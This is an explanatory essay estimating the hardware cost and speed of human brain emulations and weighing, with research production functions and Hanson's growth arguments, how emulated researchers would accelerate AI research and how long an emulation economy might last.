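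The largest simulation so far, from Fudan University, supports the idea that memory is the constraint. Each processor's memory determined how many neurons it could hold, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). But even that simplified model ran far more slowly than a real brain. Nobody has tested the calculation that 20,000 newer chips could run a more detailed brain in real time.

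This estimate could be too high or too low. Nobody has shown that an emulation would still work without its weakest synapses, and keeping them would require about 40,000 chips. The saving from event-driven programs is also uncertain. In their roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that such programs may be no faster in a densely connected network, because signals arrive at each neuron so often. Zanichelli and colleagues concede that the advantage shrinks in these networks, but still expect a large saving. Without it, moving data in and out of memory would become the bottleneck, and one emulation might need 400,000 to a million chips.

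However, AI chips are poorly suited to running emulations, and engineers could design better ones. Intel's Hala Point computer, which uses event-driven chips modelled on the brain, can hold 128 billion synapses. About 1,300 of these machines could hold as many synapses as a human brain, though the neurons and synapses would be much simpler than those assumed above.

### Why the first ems would not be fast

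A brain simulation advances in small steps, typically a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. All the chips have to finish one step and exchange signals before any can start the next. At human speed they have 100 microseconds for each step. At $N$ times human speed they have

$$t = \frac{100}{N} \text{ microseconds}$$

With 20,000 chips, each one simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for communication. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to finish the update.

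Spreading the em over more chips would give each chip less to do, but the em would be more expensive and its signals would still take time to travel. A round trip between chips takes about a microsecond, which is as long as a whole step at 100 times human speed. Sandberg and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2008 by different reasoning. They observed that simulations speed up until communication between processors limits them, and guessed that early emulations would run close to real time.

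At five times human speed, $40,000 buys five hours of thinking, at $8,000 each. A senior researcher costs perhaps $200 an hour, so an hour of the em's thinking would cost 40 times as much at its fastest speed and 200 times as much at human speed.

### Five thousand ems, or trillions

Extrapolating from chip production gives a world stock of about 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Together they could run 5,000 emulations. A more believable share of 1 per cent could run 50.

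Fifty emulations running at five times human speed, with no time off, would replace about a thousand researchers, since each would do the work of 21 people on a forty-hour week. They would cost $17.5 billion a year, and the same chips could instead run tens of thousands of copies of a present-day AI model.

Comparing emulations with other AI minds shows how much of the computing requirement comes from biological detail. By Carlsmith's estimate, one H100 has about enough raw processing power for a human-level mind, so the same 100 million chips might run 100 million of them. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects a similar number, hundreds of millions by the early 2030s. He is counting AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality, which don't have to imitate 170 trillion synapses.

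Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, and he expects ems to live in groups of about a trillion. One such group would do as much thinking as $10^{15}$ ems at human speed. If each human-speed em needs 20,000 chips, the group would need 200 billion times the stock of chips projected for 2027.

Much of this gap arises because the two estimates are for different times. The figure of 5,000 is for the first ems, running on chips borrowed from AI companies, while Hanson describes an economy that has already been through the transition. He assumes that ems are cheap, and by then factories have had time to fill whole cities with hardware. That hardware is specialised for emulation and saves energy through reversible computing, which avoids most of the heat that ordinary chips give off when they erase information.

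Hanson assumes that employers can buy a thousandfold or millionfold speed-up at a proportional price. But on AI chips, even a hundredfold speed-up is impossible at any price, because passing messages takes too long. Cheaper chips of the same design wouldn't help much. Hanson's assumption requires hardware that packs an emulation's memory and processing close together. Such hardware may well be possible, since electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, but nobody has built it for a brain.

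### When would an em cost no more than a researcher?

For the cost of an em to fall from $40,000 an hour to $200, it would have to halve between seven and eight times:

$$\log_2 \frac{40{,}000}{200} = \log_2 200 \approx 7.6$$

The number of years depends on which part of the computer sets the price. Zanichelli and colleagues give growth rates for processing speed and for two kinds of bandwidth, the rates at which data moves to and from memory and between chips. They also compare the memory of a leading supercomputer in 2004 with that of one in 2024, which had 540 times as much. Suppose that the cost of an em fell as fast as each of these has improved:

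| Hardware trend | Years for cost to halve | Years to reach $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed (3× every two years) | 1.3 | 10 |
| Supercomputer memory (540× in 20 years) | 2.2 | 17 |
| Memory bandwidth (1.6× every two years) | 2.9 | 23 |
| Bandwidth between chips (1.4× every two years) | 4.1 | 31 |

Seventeen years is the most relevant figure, because memory determines how many chips an em needs. That figure is probably optimistic, since these trends measure performance, and a machine with twice the memory often costs more than the one it replaces. But an em that already ran at five times human speed would need only 5.3 halvings, or about twelve years on the memory trend.

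Engineers might shorten the wait by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, a technique known as distillation. The gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the computing power needed for detailed emulation suggests that large savings are possible, and a two-hundredfold saving would have the same effect as all 7.6 halvings. The smaller network could probably imitate an em's next few seconds, but imitating how its beliefs and skills would develop over a year is much harder, and a researcher who couldn't develop would be of little use.

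Even at $200 an hour, an em would cost as much as the person it was copied from. Ems would add to the supply of top researchers, who are scarce at any price, but a laboratory couldn't afford a thousand times as many staff until the cost had halved another ten times, to about 20 cents an hour. On the memory trend, that would take another 22 years.

### Spare hardware

Ems will therefore be cheap only after a long period of improvement, which could come before or after the first em. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the largest project will build the first em as soon as it can afford to. Ems will be few and expensive at first, and their numbers will grow as chips get cheaper. If neuroscience is the last requirement, chips will have been getting cheaper in the meantime, and the owners of existing datacentres could run a great many ems almost immediately.

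Sandberg tried to estimate how likely each case was in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing random values for the detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, the growth of computing power, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. In each future, emulation arrived once all the requirements were in place, and he calculated how many ems a million dollars of hardware would run on that date.

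When hardware was the last requirement to be met, a million dollars could run between a thousandth of an em and one em, because a project with a budget of between a million and a billion dollars could only just afford its first. When scanning or neuroscience came last, a million dollars could often run many ems, with hundreds in some futures and billions in the extreme ones. The extreme cases combined a surprisingly simple brain with decades of cheaper computing, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

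Society would also get less warning if the bottleneck were neuroscience rather than hardware. If hardware is the bottleneck, people will see emulated mice and monkeys first and have years to prepare for emulated humans. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come after decades of little apparent progress.

In Sandberg's model, hardware was the last requirement for emulation to be met in 56 per cent of simulated futures, and neuroscience was last in 35 per cent. With older data on computing costs, neuroscience was last in 51 per cent and hardware in 32 per cent. The model rests on his own guesses, as he says, and can't establish which will come last.

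Evidence since then suggests that neuroscience is the bottleneck, because brain models now lack data more than hardware, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report. AI companies are also buying chips faster than anyone planning an emulation project in 2014 would have expected. If the first human emulation arrived in 2047, in line with Schons's optimistic forecast, and memory had kept getting cheaper at its past rate since 2027, an em that would have cost $40,000 an hour in 2027 would cost about $75 an hour.

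The chips would already be running AI, so calling this hardware "spare" may be misleading. Their owners would switch them to ems only if ems were worth more to them than the work they replaced. At $75 an hour, ems might be worth more if AI had stalled well below the level of a good researcher. Otherwise, the datacentres would probably keep running AI.

### A speed-up of a hundred billion

Some people expect ems to finish the job of building AI almost at once. Hanson reports an extreme version of their argument. When ems are cheap, there could be a million AI researchers, each 100 times as good as the average researcher today and running a million times as fast. If the world has had only about a thousand average researchers at a time, progress would speed up by a factor of

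$$\frac{10^6 \times 100 \times 10^6}{10^3} = 10^{11}$$

or a hundred billion. Research that would otherwise have taken three centuries would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson's first objection is the cost. An em running a million times as fast as a human needs at least a million times as much hardware, so a million of them need at least as much as a trillion human-speed ems. At 20,000 chips per human-speed em, that is 200 million times the world's projected stock of chips for 2027. Even if each human-speed em cost only a dollar an hour to run, a trillion of them would cost about 80 times the world's present annual output to run for a year. The em economy would have to grow enormously before it could put that much into AI research, and Hanson concludes that there would be time for a whole em era before then.

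This rules out the tenth of a second, but a much less ambitious project could still achieve a great deal. A thousand researchers working for three centuries put in 300,000 years of work. If ems really were 100 times as good as the average researcher, 3,000 of them could do the same work in one year at ordinary human speed. They would need 60 million chips, which is less than the projected stock for 2027 and would cost about a trillion dollars. Superintelligence might justify that price, though few other things would.

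The cost objection therefore rules out the most extreme speed-up, but it doesn't show that ems would have only a modest effect. The smaller plan depends on the hundredfold advantage in quality, which Hanson has good reason to doubt. If the best ems were only three times as good as average, the same work would take 100,000 of them one year, and they would need 20 times as many chips as the world is likely to have in 2027. The plan also assumes that 3,000 researchers can achieve in one year what a much smaller group would achieve over three centuries, and research seldom scales that well.

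## How much faster would AI research go with more researchers?

On fairly ordinary assumptions, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up AI research about thirtyfold if the number of computers grew in proportion, and less than twofold if the researchers had to share the existing computers. It's hard to say which figure is closer to the truth, because economists haven't managed to measure how well extra thinking makes up for a shortage of experiments. Ems would probably do better than the same number of newly hired humans, since they could also think faster, and scientists could learn from studying the ems' brains.

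### A formula for research progress

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that relates the inputs of research to its output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of AI algorithms. If $A$ doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of an AI system on the same chips. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which $A$ improves. $L$ is research labour, $K$ is the computing power available for experiments, and $F$ combines the two into total research effort. The constant $\theta$ only sets the scale.

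The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much a field speeds up when more people work on it at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, the rate grows with the square root of effort, so a field needs four times the effort to go twice as fast. Groups that unknowingly do the same work lower $\lambda$, as do tasks that can't start until others finish.

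The exponent $\phi$ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. If $\phi$ is 1, the same effort always improves algorithms by the same percentage. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find. For example, if $\phi$ is 0.5 and algorithms have become four times as good, the same effort improves them by half as large a percentage each year as it did at first.

People often call both effects "diminishing returns", but they have different consequences for ems. If ems multiply research effort by a constant factor, they shorten the easy early work and the hard later work in the same proportion. A thirtyfold speed-up would turn 30 years of work into one year whatever the value of $\phi$, because the 30 years already reflects the difficulty of the remaining ideas.

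Whitfill and Wu combine labour and computing power with another standard formula:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is above 1, researchers short of chips can keep making progress by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When it is below 1, labour and computing power are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do unless they get more chips. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

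### A thousand times the researchers

Suppose a laboratory gets 1,000 times as much labour. If its computing power also grows 1,000-fold, so does its total effort. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, progress is then $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, times as fast.

Now suppose that computing power stays fixed, that it has the same weight as labour, and that $\sigma$ is 0.5. Both exponents in the formula for $F$ become $-1$, and total effort is

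$$F = \left(\frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{0.5}{1000}\right)^{-1} \approx 1.998$$

A million times the labour would still not quite double it. More researchers can shrink the labour term almost to nothing, but the computing term stays at 0.5. The table gives the speed-up for other assumptions, always with equal weights:

| Computing power for experiments | No parallel losses (λ = 1) | Square root (λ = 0.5) |
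|---|---|---|
| Grows 1,000-fold too | 1,000 | 32 |
| Fixed, but labour replaces it easily (σ = 2) | 266 | 16 |
| Fixed, borderline case (σ = 1) | 32 | 5.6 |
| Fixed, and labour replaces it poorly (σ = 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.4 |

If AI needed another 30 years of work at today's level of effort, the speedups in the right-hand column would shorten this to between eleven months and 21 years.

A plan to do three centuries of AI research in one year by hiring ems needs 300 times the research labour, and it finishes on time only if progress is proportional to labour. If progress grows with the square root of labour and there is plenty of computing power, the research takes about 17 years. With fixed computing power and $\sigma$ at 0.5, it takes more than 200 years.

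### Faster thinkers and slower experiments

A laboratory that runs its ems faster avoids some of the parallel losses. If everyone in a field of $N$ researchers speeds up by a factor of $s$, the field still has only $N$ people, so they duplicate each other's work no more than before. Tasks that depend on one another also finish sooner. As long as experiments keep up, the rate of progress is proportional to

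$$s \times N^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, having 1,000 times as many researchers makes research go about 32 times faster, while running the same researchers 1,000 times faster makes it go 1,000 times faster. Both need about the same amount of hardware if, as Hanson thinks, an em's cost is proportional to its speed.

The first ems probably couldn't run much faster than five times human speed, but even that would help. With 1,000 times as many researchers at human speed, research would go about 32 times faster. With 200 times as many at five times human speed, it would go $5 \times \sqrt{200}$, or about 71, times faster.

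Experiments don't speed up when researchers think faster, so a laboratory whose researchers think five times as fast but use the same datacentre can run only a fifth as many experiments per subjective year. Spreading a training run over more chips can make it finish sooner, but only up to a point, because training a neural network is a series of updates that each start from the result of the last. If a large training run takes three months and each new model depends on lessons from the one before, ten generations take two and a half years, even if the researchers need no time to think.

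Fast ems would have a strong incentive to learn as much as possible from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose better ones, or try ideas out on a small scale first. An em with a subjective year to wait could also check the code for mistakes or try to prove that the idea won't work. This fits Salamon's expectation that ems would favour AI built on deep theory. However, nobody knows how much progress AI researchers could make this way, since they have never had so much time to think between experiments.

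### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). For a range of industries, products and firms, the paper divides the rate of improvement by the effective number of researchers working on it. This ratio, called research productivity, fell sharply. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, lists computing, medicine and major crops among the fields that need ever more research spending to keep improving.

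Their main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. The industry therefore had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep progress steady.

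Even though ideas got much harder to find, chip density doubled about every two years, or five times in each of those decades. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with five doublings of density.

Economists sometimes call this ratio $r$. In a field that has grown steadily for a long time, it equals

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

A steady trend is enough to estimate the ratio $r$, but not the two exponents separately. For chips, $r$ is about 5, which could mean that $\lambda$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0.8, or that $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\phi$ is 0.9. Both would look the same in the historical record, but a sudden thousandfold increase in research effort would speed up progress 1,000 times in the first case and about 32 times in the second. The work of Bloom and colleagues is therefore good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it can't be used to determine how much the sudden arrival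 of many ems would speed up research.

### Hanson's square root

Hanson says that where people have measured how progress varies with the number of researchers, it looks more like a square root ($\lambda = 1/2$) than a straight line ($\lambda = 1$). In *The Age of Em*, he claims more generally that increasing research funding usually increases progress by a much smaller proportion, citing a 2011 work by Alston and others.

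The blogger Scott Alexander looked up that source for his *Book Review* (2016) and found that it related crop productivity to government funding of agricultural research. It didn't cover other fields or private funding, which Alexander says usually has a much larger effect than public funding. He thought this was very weak support for a surprising claim about AI.

Alexander is right that the source doesn't support such a general claim. Agricultural research also has to wait for plants to grow, whereas a programmer can often test an idea within minutes. Agricultural research is therefore a poor guide to research on small AI models, though it may be a better guide to research by fast ems who spend subjective years waiting for a training run.

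Hanson also argues that doubling the number of researchers in a field will probably double the number of papers but not necessarily the amount of useful progress, because most innovation doesn't come from formal research. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, he says, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, but he sees little sign that they do.

The comparison between countries is less informative than it looks, because ideas cross borders. A country that does very little research can still buy better computers, so some of the benefits of research show up as growth in countries that didn't fund it. The point about formal research also seems weaker for AI, where a handful of companies with large research staffs train the leading models.

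A square root is therefore a reasonable but rough guess for AI. With a thousand times as many researchers, $\lambda$ is unlikely to be close to 1, because some work would be duplicated and some tasks would have to wait for others.

### When AI starts doing the research

So far the number of researchers has been a fixed multiple of today's. Once AI can do research itself, the labour supply grows whenever algorithms improve, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. If computing power doesn't get in the way, $L$ becomes proportional to $A$ and the formula turns into

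$$\dot{A} \propto A^{\phi + \lambda}$$

Progress then accelerates without any new chips if $\phi + \lambda > 1$, or equivalently, if $r > 1$. Many authors call this a software intelligence explosion.

Eth and Tom Davidson examined the possibility in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the report among studies that found past improvements in algorithms weren't enough to sustain acceleration by themselves. Any explosion would have to come from the additional feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research.

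Estimates of $r$ for AI are close to the threshold or somewhat above it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and notes that the data are limited. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. A doubling of research effort goes with a nearly fourfold improvement in algorithms if $r$ is 1.9, and a twofold improvement if $r$ is 1. At 1, automated research would neither speed up nor slow down.

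The number of ems can grow as chips and emulation software improve, but it doesn't benefit from this loop in the same way. A better algorithm for training language models doesn't let a company run more ems, because an em's software has to follow the workings of a brain. Ems would therefore matter most while AI was still too weak to do research by itself. After that, if $r$ is above 1 and chips aren't the bottleneck, AIs doing research could soon outnumber ems.

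### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI companies use a lot of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research and development computing on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of released models. Ems would need the same chips as these experiments. If each em needed 20,000 chips, a company with a million chips would have to give up half of them to run 25 ems.

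Whether this would be worthwhile depends on $\sigma$. The research group Epoch AI has argued that labour and equipment are often complements elsewhere in the economy, so we should expect some complementarity in AI research too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this argument, along with Epoch's admission that it knew of no good estimate for AI.

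Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. During this period, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If it can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee.

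In the simpler of two models, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, $\sigma$, at 2.58. A company with this elasticity uses about six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing power. By this estimate, labour and computing power are good substitutes, and a laboratory with plenty of emulated minds could manage with few chips for experiments.

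The other model counts experiments rather than raw computing power. Researchers may need to test their ideas on AI models nearly as large as the best existing ones, and those have grown so quickly that each test has become more expensive even though computing power has become cheaper. The price of a test rose faster than wages, but companies still didn't replace tests with people. With this model, Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, so the estimate is best read as about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

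Neither result is very secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. They acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if this proportion changed much, because the assumption holds the number of large experiments constant. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training, although it may separate the two differently.

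The simpler model also has a problem, because its estimate of $\sigma$ depends on how computing power is priced. When Whitfill and Wu calculated that price another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which suggests complements but is too close to 1 to be sure. They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but it makes a large difference to whether there is a bottleneck. They show that if $\sigma$ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires $\phi$ to be above 1. With $\phi$ above 1, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which seems implausible.

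The ceiling on progress is also very sensitive to $\sigma$ and to the weight given to computing power. With equal weights, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the ceiling from two to five times the present effort. Keeping $\sigma$ at 0.5 but giving computing power a weight of only 0.1 raises it to ten times.

Another reason to doubt that the twofold ceiling would hold for an enormous change in labour is that the formula treats labour and computing power alike. It therefore implies that a laboratory with a fixed staff could never more than double its effort by getting more computing power, which can't be true if the laboratory goes from one pocket calculator to a datacentre. Researchers change their methods over such a range, and the right value of $\sigma$ or $\gamma$ probably changes too.

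Computing power is therefore likely to limit ems seriously at first, while they use AI companies' current methods. Over subjective decades, they might find methods that need far fewer large experiments, so the limit would probably become less severe. But it would be rash to count on that, because ems may be able to learn some facts about large models only by training them.

### AI workers in 2026

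Language models that write code and run experiments are already cheap digital labour, so their effect on research is a partial test of how emulated minds would affect it. Results so far show a large increase in activity but a smaller increase in finished work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Programmers who write code faster still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

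The AI company Anthropic says its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that surveyed staff thought Claude made them about four times as productive. But Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress. These measurements cover different periods, so they don't give an exact exponent, but the gain in producing better AI is much smaller than the gain in writing code.

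Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to ask whether AI is already improving fast enough to sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent, so that the gain from one doubling is enough to produce the next.

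Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If productivity really quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point, which is well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But the gain per point has probably been rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also puts past gains below the threshold and suggests that newer systems are approaching it.

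These AI workers cannot do everything a human researcher can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only humans can do. If AI does 80 per cent of the work instantly and people do the remaining 20 per cent at their old pace, research goes only five times as fast, however many AI workers the laboratory has. An em of a good researcher could also do the remaining 20 per cent.

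Current models are also better at some research tasks than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Their judgement seems to be improving. In a test of research decisions at Anthropic, models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

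The same amount of human-equivalent labour would probably achieve more than the modest gains of 2026, because AI workers lack skills that ems would have. A shortage of chips for experiments limits both, but it would limit ems more, since each em needs so many chips just to run. If AI workers acquire the missing skills before anyone builds an em, ems will lose their main advantage.

### Learning from a running brain

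Emulations would also let scientists study a working human brain in ways that are impossible now. They could read the state of every simulated neuron and synapse in an em. They could also pause the em halfway through solving a problem, save it, change one connection, and run it again from the same point to see what difference the change made.

Alexander thought that ems could advance brain science very quickly. It is hard to experiment on a living human brain without killing the patient, and governments rightly object to such experiments. He suggested that scientists could instead run a randomised trial on thousands of ems copied from the same person, and use a saved file to restore any that died. He assumed that this would be legal and that the ems would agree to it.

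Researchers would already know the brain's learning rules by the time they had a useful em, since nobody can build one without those rules. By studying a running em, they could also learn how billions of neurons work together to plan or form a new concept.

Hanson expects that inspecting and altering ems would speed up AI only modestly, and he doubts the gain would reach a factor of two relative to other fields. He compares a brain to a tangled program that someone else wrote and that a programmer can see only as machine code. She can trace every instruction and still learn very little about how to write a good program.

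AI research gives this comparison some support. Developers can read and change every number inside a language model and run it again, yet they still can't explain how it does most of what it does. A brain has far more connections, and nobody designed it to be easy to understand.

But Hanson's limit of two is based on judgement rather than calculation, and here too one lucky discovery could make up for many useless experiments. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a discovery that doubled the rate of progress would help as much as quadrupling the research effort, so even a gain near Hanson's limit would be valuable.

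Scientists could also use what they learned to improve the ems. Alexander suggested simulated stimulants that would act only on the parts of the brain where they were useful, without the side effects of a drug. If such a change made one em 20 per cent more productive, its owner could apply it to every copy at once.

The first experiments would be too expensive to run often. At $40,000 an hour per em, a trial with 1,000 copies would cost $40 million an hour.

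## How long would an emulation economy last before AI arrived?

If AI is still centuries away at today's pace, an em economy might last about a year before AI overtook it. Hanson reached this estimate with a short calculation that counts economic doublings instead of years. He made it around 2016, when AI looked much further off than it does now. If only a few years of AI work remain, AI would overtake the em economy soon after it began.

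### Ten doublings in ten months

Hanson set out the calculation on his blog, Overcoming Bias, to answer readers who thought that AI would follow the first ems within hours. He assumes that the economy grows mainly through innovation, so output doubles only when people have roughly doubled their abilities, averaged over every sector. If AI, as one of those sectors, keeps its usual pace relative to the others, anything that makes the whole economy double sooner brings AI sooner in the same proportion.

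Hanson takes three centuries as the time AI needs at past rates, and fifteen years as the time the world economy takes to double:

$$\frac{300 \text{ years}}{15 \text{ years per doubling}} = 20 \text{ doublings}$$

Suppose that ems arrive when AI is halfway to human level. The economy must then double ten more times before AI reaches that level. This would take 150 years at today's growth rate, but ten months if the em economy doubles every month.

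Ems would bring AI forward by almost 150 calendar years, but it would still arrive after the same number of economic doublings, ten. Hanson expects typical ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, so the ten months before AI arrived would contain at least ten subjective centuries. Subjective time is the right measure for his purpose, which was to show that the em era would be long enough to be worth writing a book about.

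He then makes two corrections. Today's economy grows mostly because people build better machines, since nobody can double the number of workers every fifteen years. An em economy could also grow without new inventions, by building more hardware and running more ems on it. If half of its growth came from this, each step of innovation would take two doublings, so ten steps would take twenty doublings, or twenty months.

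The other correction shortens the era. Even if studying ems' brains made AI research advance twice as fast as other innovation, which Hanson doubts, five doublings would remain. He also expects computer hardware to improve more slowly relative to other technology than it did in past decades, which would slow AI.

Hanson thinks a huge supply of fast researchers wouldn't favour AI by more than this because ems could do research on anything. An investor who can hire a million fast minds to work on AI can also hire them to work on batteries or medicine, so the whole economy would speed up and AI would keep roughly its old place in it. Fields that have to wait for physical processes would fall behind, but he thinks they could make up much of the loss by spending more.

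This seems too optimistic about fields other than AI. A new alloy would still need time in a furnace, and a patient would take as long to recover as before, but AI research happens almost entirely on computers. If physical delays held back most other innovation, AI research could run several times faster than the average, unless a shortage of chips for experiments slowed it too.

### When would ems delay AI?

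All of Hanson's cases fit one formula. Let $T$ be the time from cheap ems to AI:

$$T = \frac{N \times d}{g \times u}$$

$N$ is the number of doublings that AI would still need at today's mix of growth, and $d$ is the doubling time of the em economy. $g$ is the share of growth that comes from innovation, relative to today's share, and $u$ is the speed of AI research relative to innovation in general, compared with today.

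| Case | N | d | g | u | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's basic calculation | 10 | 1 month | 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| Half of growth comes from making more ems | 10 | 1 month | ½ | 1 | 20 months |
| AI research runs twice as fast as other innovation | 10 | 1 month | 1 | 2 | 5 months |
| Both corrections | 10 | 1 month | ½ | 2 | 10 months |
| Basic calculation with slower growth | 10 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 10 years |

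The formula also gives the point at which ems would stop speeding AI up and start delaying it. Without ems, $N$ doublings take $15N$ years, or $180N$ months. With monthly doublings, ems delay AI by the calendar only if

$$\frac{N}{g \times u} > 180N, \quad \text{that is,} \quad g \times u < \frac{1}{180}$$

With yearly doublings, the threshold is 1/15. These thresholds follow arithmetically from Hanson's model, though he doesn't give them. They don't depend on $N$, so they are the same however far away AI is. Hanson counts doublings only up to human-level AI. Superintelligence would presumably need more, but those wouldn't change the thresholds either.

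Growth by copying alone can't bring the product that low. If $g$ were 1/180, each step of innovation would come with 179 doublings purely from making more ems and machines. That would multiply their number by about $10^{54}$, but the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Even reaching the threshold for yearly doublings would take 14 doublings from copying per step, or about $10^{42}$ times as many ems after ten steps. The economy would run out of material and slow down long before that.

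So the delay would have to come from $u$. Ems would have to neglect AI so thoroughly that it advanced less than a hundredth as fast as their other technology. They might do that if they had no use for AI or were determined not to build it, but the ordinary economics of a growing em society wouldn't lead them to.

### An estimate from past eras

Hanson also estimates the length of the em era from past growth, without using any information about AI. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models world output since two million BC as three periods of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about 8.9 times during the hunting era and 7.6 times during the farming era. If the em era also lasted eight or nine doublings, and each took a month, it would end within nine months. In his talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives a slightly longer estimate of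 "a year or two" before something else happens. He doesn't say what, though AI is the obvious candidate.

This estimate and the ten months above both assume monthly doublings, so they agree only on the number of doublings, about ten.

The method has also failed once. Hanson's paper applies it to the industrial era and finds that the era would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted as many doublings as the hunting or farming era. Its end is therefore 30 to 50 years overdue, or two to three doublings at the present rate. In an economy that doubled every month, an error of the same number of doublings would make the era only two or three months longer than predicted.

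A deeper objection is that nobody knows when this sort of extrapolation is valid. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* favors reasoning from what causes an event over reasoning from the timing of similar past events. Two completed eras are very little to extrapolate from. But Hanson also has a causal argument for fast growth, which deserves more attention than the historical pattern.

### Could an economy double every month?

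The historical argument for monthly doubling extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth. In a 2008 article quoted by the economics site Econlib (2008), Hanson wrote that another transition like the last two would speed up growth 60 to 250 times, and that the economy would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing today's doubling time of fifteen years by the same factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range probably starts from the six-year doubling time he estimates for a fully industrial economy.

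The causal argument is that ems would remove a limit on growth, the supply of labour. Factories can make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them. With ems, a factory that makes computers would in effect be making workers, so the economy could grow as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. According to a passage quoted in Alexander's *Book Review*, Hanson estimates that a machine shop today takes one to three months to produce machines of similar quantity, variety and value to its own. Decades ago, engineers sketched systems that would copy themselves almost completely in six to twelve months.

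Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, thinks this is absurd. He wrote on Econlib in 2016 that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, whatever happens with AI. He argued that something as simple as zoning could prevent it, as could shortages of natural resources or suitable land. In a longer exchange on Econlib, he said that even if ems were invented, a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling would be a generous estimate. He predicted that at least 95 per cent of economists who study growth empirically would agree.

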